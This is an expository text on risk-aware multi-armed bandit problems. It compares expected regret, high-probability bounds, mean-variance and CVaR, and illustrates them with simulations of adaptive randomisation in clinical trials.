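Suppose that a safe arm always gives a reward of 1, while a volatile arm gives normally distributed rewards with mean 1.1 and standard deviation 10. The volatile arm has the higher mean, so each play of the safe arm adds 0.1 to the pseudo-regret. If a policy keeps its pseudo-regret over n = 10,000 rounds at or below 100 with probability 99%, then with that probability it plays the safe arm at most 1,000 times and the volatile arm at least 9,000 times.

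The table compares playing only one of the arms for all 10,000 plays.

| | Safe arm | Volatile arm |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-regret | 1,000 | 0 |
| Mean total reward | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Total reward on the worst 1% of runs | 10,000 | 8,674 or less |
| Smallest 99% bound on realised regret | 1,000 | 2,326 |

A policy that always plays the volatile arm has zero pseudo-regret on every run, but it earns less than the safe arm on 16% of runs. A bound on pseudo-regret therefore does not protect against volatile rewards.

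A bound on realised regret does account for volatility. Since the benchmark nμ* is fixed at 11,000, limiting realised regret to b is the same as guaranteeing a total reward of at least 11,000 − b. By this measure, the safe arm is better at δ = 1%, but standard policies are still designed to find the arm with the higher mean.

This matters less for the total reward over a long run. After a million plays, the volatile arm's expected total is ten standard deviations above the safe arm's. The volatile arm's average after n plays is below 1 exactly when its total is below n, so by the time the policy can reliably tell which arm has the higher mean, that arm is very likely to have the higher total as well.

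Volatility can still do harm during the run. An investor with reserves of 100 who always plays the volatile arm has about a 10% chance of ever running out of money, even if the run never ends. In other cases, each reward matters separately. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) gives the example of someone travelling to an important meeting, who might prefer a slightly slower route with a more predictable travel time. In a medical trial, each reward is a different patient's outcome, and a treatment that works best on average may have severe side effects for some patients.

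### Mean–variance

Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, therefore change which arm counts as best. They give each arm the mean–variance

MVᵢ = σᵢ² − ρμᵢ

and call the arm with the lowest value the best. The user chooses the risk tolerance ρ ≥ 0. With ρ = 0 only the variance matters, and as ρ grows the ranking approaches the usual one by means. In the example above, the safe arm has a mean–variance of −ρ and the volatile arm has 100 − 1.1ρ, so the safe arm is best unless ρ is above 1,000. *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2014) extends the approach to other functions of the mean and variance.

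A policy's regret per play is then the mean–variance of the rewards on its run minus that of the best arm's rewards. Switching between arms with different means adds variance, which Sani and colleagues call exploration risk. For instance, if one arm always gives a reward of 0 and the other always gives a reward of 1, alternating between them produces rewards with a variance of 1/4, although neither arm has any variance.

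The MV-LCB policy plays the arm with the smallest lower confidence bound on its mean–variance. On a fixed problem with a unique best arm, its expected pseudo-regret per play, including exploration risk, is of order (ln n)/n. But if two arms have the same mean–variance and different means, it plays both about equally often. The resulting regret per play is a quarter of the squared difference in means, and it does not shrink as n grows.

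Exploring for a fixed time and then committing avoids this. Sani and colleagues show that if the policy explores for K(n/14)^(2/3) plays, its expected pseudo-regret per play is at most 2K/n^(1/3) on every problem. For two arms and a million plays, the policy explores for about 3,440 plays and the bound is 0.04 per play. The bound on total regret is of order n^(2/3), compared with √n for the usual worst-case regret. In *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure* (2016), Vakili and Zhao proved that no policy can improve on n^(2/3) in the worst case, so mean–variance problems are harder than the usual ones.

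Low mean–variance regret does not imply that results vary little from run to run. Sani and colleagues compare two policies on a pair of arms, one with a constant reward of 0 and the other with a constant reward of 1. One policy alternates between the arms, and the other picks an arm at random and stays with it.

| | Alternate | Pick one at random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of rewards within a run | 1/4 | 0 |
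| Total reward | n/2 | 0 or n, equally likely |
| Expected regret | n/2 | n/2 |
| Smallest 99% bound on pseudo-regret | n/2 | n |

Picking an arm at random does better under mean–variance with ρ = 0, while alternating does better under a high-probability bound on ordinary regret. The alternating policy's ordinary regret is n/2, because always playing the better arm would earn n, although Sani and colleagues describe that regret as very small.

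Mean–variance also counts unexpectedly high rewards as risk. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0 and another gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. With ρ = 0.1, their mean–variances are 0 and 0.2. Lower is better, so the arm that always gives 0 ranks higher.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) considers only bad outcomes. For a reward X and a fraction α, it is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes:

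CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

where q(u) is the u-quantile of X, so q(0.05) is the 5th percentile. The best arm is the one with the highest CVaR. Some papers apply the formula to losses, which reverses the sign. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for CVaR Bandits* (2020), for example, rules out any arm whose CVaR, measured as a loss, exceeds a given threshold.

At α = 5%, the safe arm has a CVaR of 1 and the volatile arm has a CVaR of −19.5, so a policy that uses CVaR would choose the safe arm. Estimating CVaR takes more data than estimating a mean because only the lowest rewards count, which at α = 5% means five of the first hundred.

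The result depends on whether the user applies CVaR to single rewards or to the total. After 10,000 plays of the volatile arm, the worst 5% of runs average about 8,940 in total, which is below the safe arm's 10,000. After a million plays, they average about 1,079,000, which is above the safe arm's 1,000,000. With mean–variance, the ranking of the arms doesn't depend on the number of plays, because the mean and variance of the total both grow in proportion to it.

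An early bandit algorithm used CVaR to choose arms, but its designers still aimed for low standard expected regret. *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* points out that they assumed the arm with the highest mean also had the lowest risk. The volatile arm violates this assumption.

### What an upper quantile leaves out

A high-probability bound gives no information about the size of the losses on runs where it fails. It can also make pooling independent runs look dangerous. Suppose a policy's regret is 5,000 with probability 0.8% and zero otherwise, so its 99th percentile is 0. Over two independent runs, the probability of at least one loss of 5,000 is about 1.6%, so the 99th percentile of the total regret is 5,000.

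CVaR, here the average regret on the worst 1% of runs, avoids both problems. It is 4,000 for a single run and about 5,030 for the total of two, less than twice as much. The CVaR of a total never exceeds the sum of the separate CVaRs. This property is one of the conditions for a "coherent" risk measure, and *Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) prefers CVaR to quantiles because CVaR is coherent.

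Some high-probability bounds limit CVaR as well. If one policy satisfies B(δ) = a + c ln(1/δ) for every δ, then the average regret on its worst fraction δ of runs is at most

(1/δ) ∫₀^δ B(u) du = B(δ) + c

With a = 50 and c = 20, the regret bound at δ = 1% is 142, and the average regret over the worst 1% of runs is at most 162.

Upper bounds are also an unreliable way to compare policies, because a policy with a higher proven bound can have lower regret on nearly every run. Even a single policy can have more than one bound. The bounds of 9,235 and 6,770 for Exp3-IX, for example, apply to the same policy with the same parameters and differ only in the algebra used to derive them.

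A user who can specify plausible reward distributions can compare the policies themselves by simulation. In 10,000 simulated runs, about 100 fall beyond the 99th percentile, which is enough to estimate that percentile reasonably well. Assessing much rarer failures still requires exact calculations or proofs.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Clinical trials are the standard example of a high-stakes bandit problem. Most trials randomise patients equally between treatments. Adaptive randomisation instead tries to give more patients the better treatment by raising the probability of the one that has done better so far. Thall, Fox and Wathen (2015), in *Statistical controversies in clinical research*, warn that this can assign many more patients to the worse treatment.

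They give detailed figures in a companion chapter, *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials* (2014). They simulated trials of up to 200 patients with two treatments, A and B, and ran each design 10,000 times. Let p be the posterior probability that B is better. The adaptive designs assign the next patient to B with probability

pᶜ/(pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)

With c = 1 this is Thompson sampling, and a smaller c keeps the probability closer to 50%. The trial stops once p is above 99% or below 1%. The table shows the results for success rates of 25% on A and 35% on B. In the row where c rises, c is proportional to the number of patients so far and reaches 1/2 at patient 200.

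| Design | Mean number of patients on A | Over 20 more patients on A than on B | Correctly finds B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling (c = 1) | 48 | 13.8% | 30% |
| c = 1/2 | 52 | 6.9% | 41% |
| c rising from 0 to 1/2 | 57 | 2.8% | 44% |
| Equal randomisation, same stopping rule | 67 | 0% | 46% |
| Equal randomisation, four planned analyses | 90 | 0% | 34% |

The equal designs randomise in blocks of eight, which keeps the two groups nearly the same size.

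The gap is 0.1, so Thompson sampling has an expected pseudo-regret of 4.8 successes, compared with 6.7 for equal randomisation with the same stopping rule. But in 2.5% of trials, Thompson sampling gives A to at least 164 more patients than B, so its pseudo-regret is 16.4 or more. Under equal randomisation, pseudo-regret cannot be much above 10. A user with linear utility who considers only the patients in the trial would choose Thompson sampling, while one who wants a low 97.5th percentile of pseudo-regret would choose equal randomisation.

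Randomising the first 20 patients equally reduces the chance of a large imbalance under Thompson sampling from 13.8% to 8.4%. The chance is also lower when the difference between treatments is larger. With success rates of 25% and 45%, it is 4.8% even without the initial period of equal randomisation.

Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, reply that these results do not apply to adaptive randomisation in general. They simulated the same success rates of 25% and 35% with 200 patients but no early stopping. Under Thompson sampling, the chance that the worse treatment received over 20 more patients than the better one was again about 14%. It was about 7% when each patient's treatment was decided by a coin toss, and 1% or less for four other adaptive rules. When the better treatment's success rate was above about 40%, all the adaptive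 rules had a lower risk than coin tossing.

Robertson and colleagues also point out that an imbalance matters less when the treatments are nearly equal. Regret, unlike a count of patients, takes this into account. With a gap of 0.1 between the success rates, a split of 110 to 90 in favour of the worse treatment loses only one more expected success than an equal split. They also quote a risk of up to 43% from the earlier simulations. In the companion chapter, this figure is for two treatments with the same success rate, so neither group received a worse treatment.

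More recent simulations support both sides. Pawel and Held (2025), in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization*, find that Thompson sampling can increase the risk of such an imbalance when the difference between treatments is small, but often reduces it when the difference is large. Their own method adds the hypothesis that the treatments are equally good and assigns a patient to the new treatment with probability

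P(new treatment better) + ½ P(treatments equal)

If these probabilities are 20% and 50%, the new treatment gets the next patient with probability 45%. Giving the hypothesis of equality a prior probability of 75% reduced large imbalances and improved the final estimates, but also led to fewer successes during the trial.

A trial also has to produce evidence for treating later patients, which regret within the trial does not measure. When Thall and colleagues simulated trials with success rates of 25% and 45%, Thompson sampling found the better treatment in 59% of trials, compared with 86% for equal randomisation with four planned analyses. When the treatments were equally good, Thompson sampling wrongly declared one better in 18% of trials, compared with 5% for equal randomisation.

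A 1980s trial of ECMO, a form of life support for newborns, showed how a trial with low regret can produce weak evidence. An adaptive rule assigned eleven babies to ECMO, and all of them survived. Only one baby was assigned to the standard treatment, and that baby died. Pawel and Held calculate that someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the treatments were equally effective should have been only 86% confident afterwards that ECMO was better. The result was so controversial that researchers ran a second randomised trial.

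Trials also need to keep assignments unpredictable, so that doctors cannot influence which patients receive which treatment. Kundu, Dey and Biswas (2026), in *Randomized Adaptive Sequential Allocation and the Limits of Bounded Exposure to Inferior Treatments*, prove that this increases regret. They study rules that assign the worse treatment with probability Φ(−D/c), where D is the observed difference in average results and c is a fixed constant. As the trial grows, the share of patients on the worse treatment approaches Φ(−Δ/c), where Δ is the true difference. This limit is always positive, so regret grows linearly with the number of patients. With Δ = 0.5 and c = 0.25, the share is 2.3%.

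Kundu and colleagues contrast this with a rule that always chooses the treatment with the higher average so far. Under that rule, the size of the smaller group stays bounded. But the larger group sometimes gets the worse treatment, so the rule's expected regret is linear too.

### Which guarantee suits which decision

| What the user needs | Suitable guarantee |
|---|---|
| Low total loss over many independent runs, or the best average on one run | Expected regret |
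| A small chance that bad choices cost more than a set amount on one run | High-probability bound on pseudo-regret, with δ set by the harm |
| A limit on how bad the failed runs are | CVaR of regret, or a logarithmic bound that one policy satisfies for every δ |
| A total reward above a set level | High-probability bound on realised regret, or CVaR of the total reward |
| Few very bad individual rewards | CVaR of each arm's rewards |
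| Steady rewards within a run | Mean–variance |
| A reliable choice of treatment for later patients | Bound on the probability of identifying the wrong arm |

A user may need more than one of these. For example, the designers of a clinical trial could fix the acceptable probability of a wrong conclusion, limit the chance of a large imbalance towards the worse treatment, and then choose the design with the lowest expected regret among those that meet both conditions.
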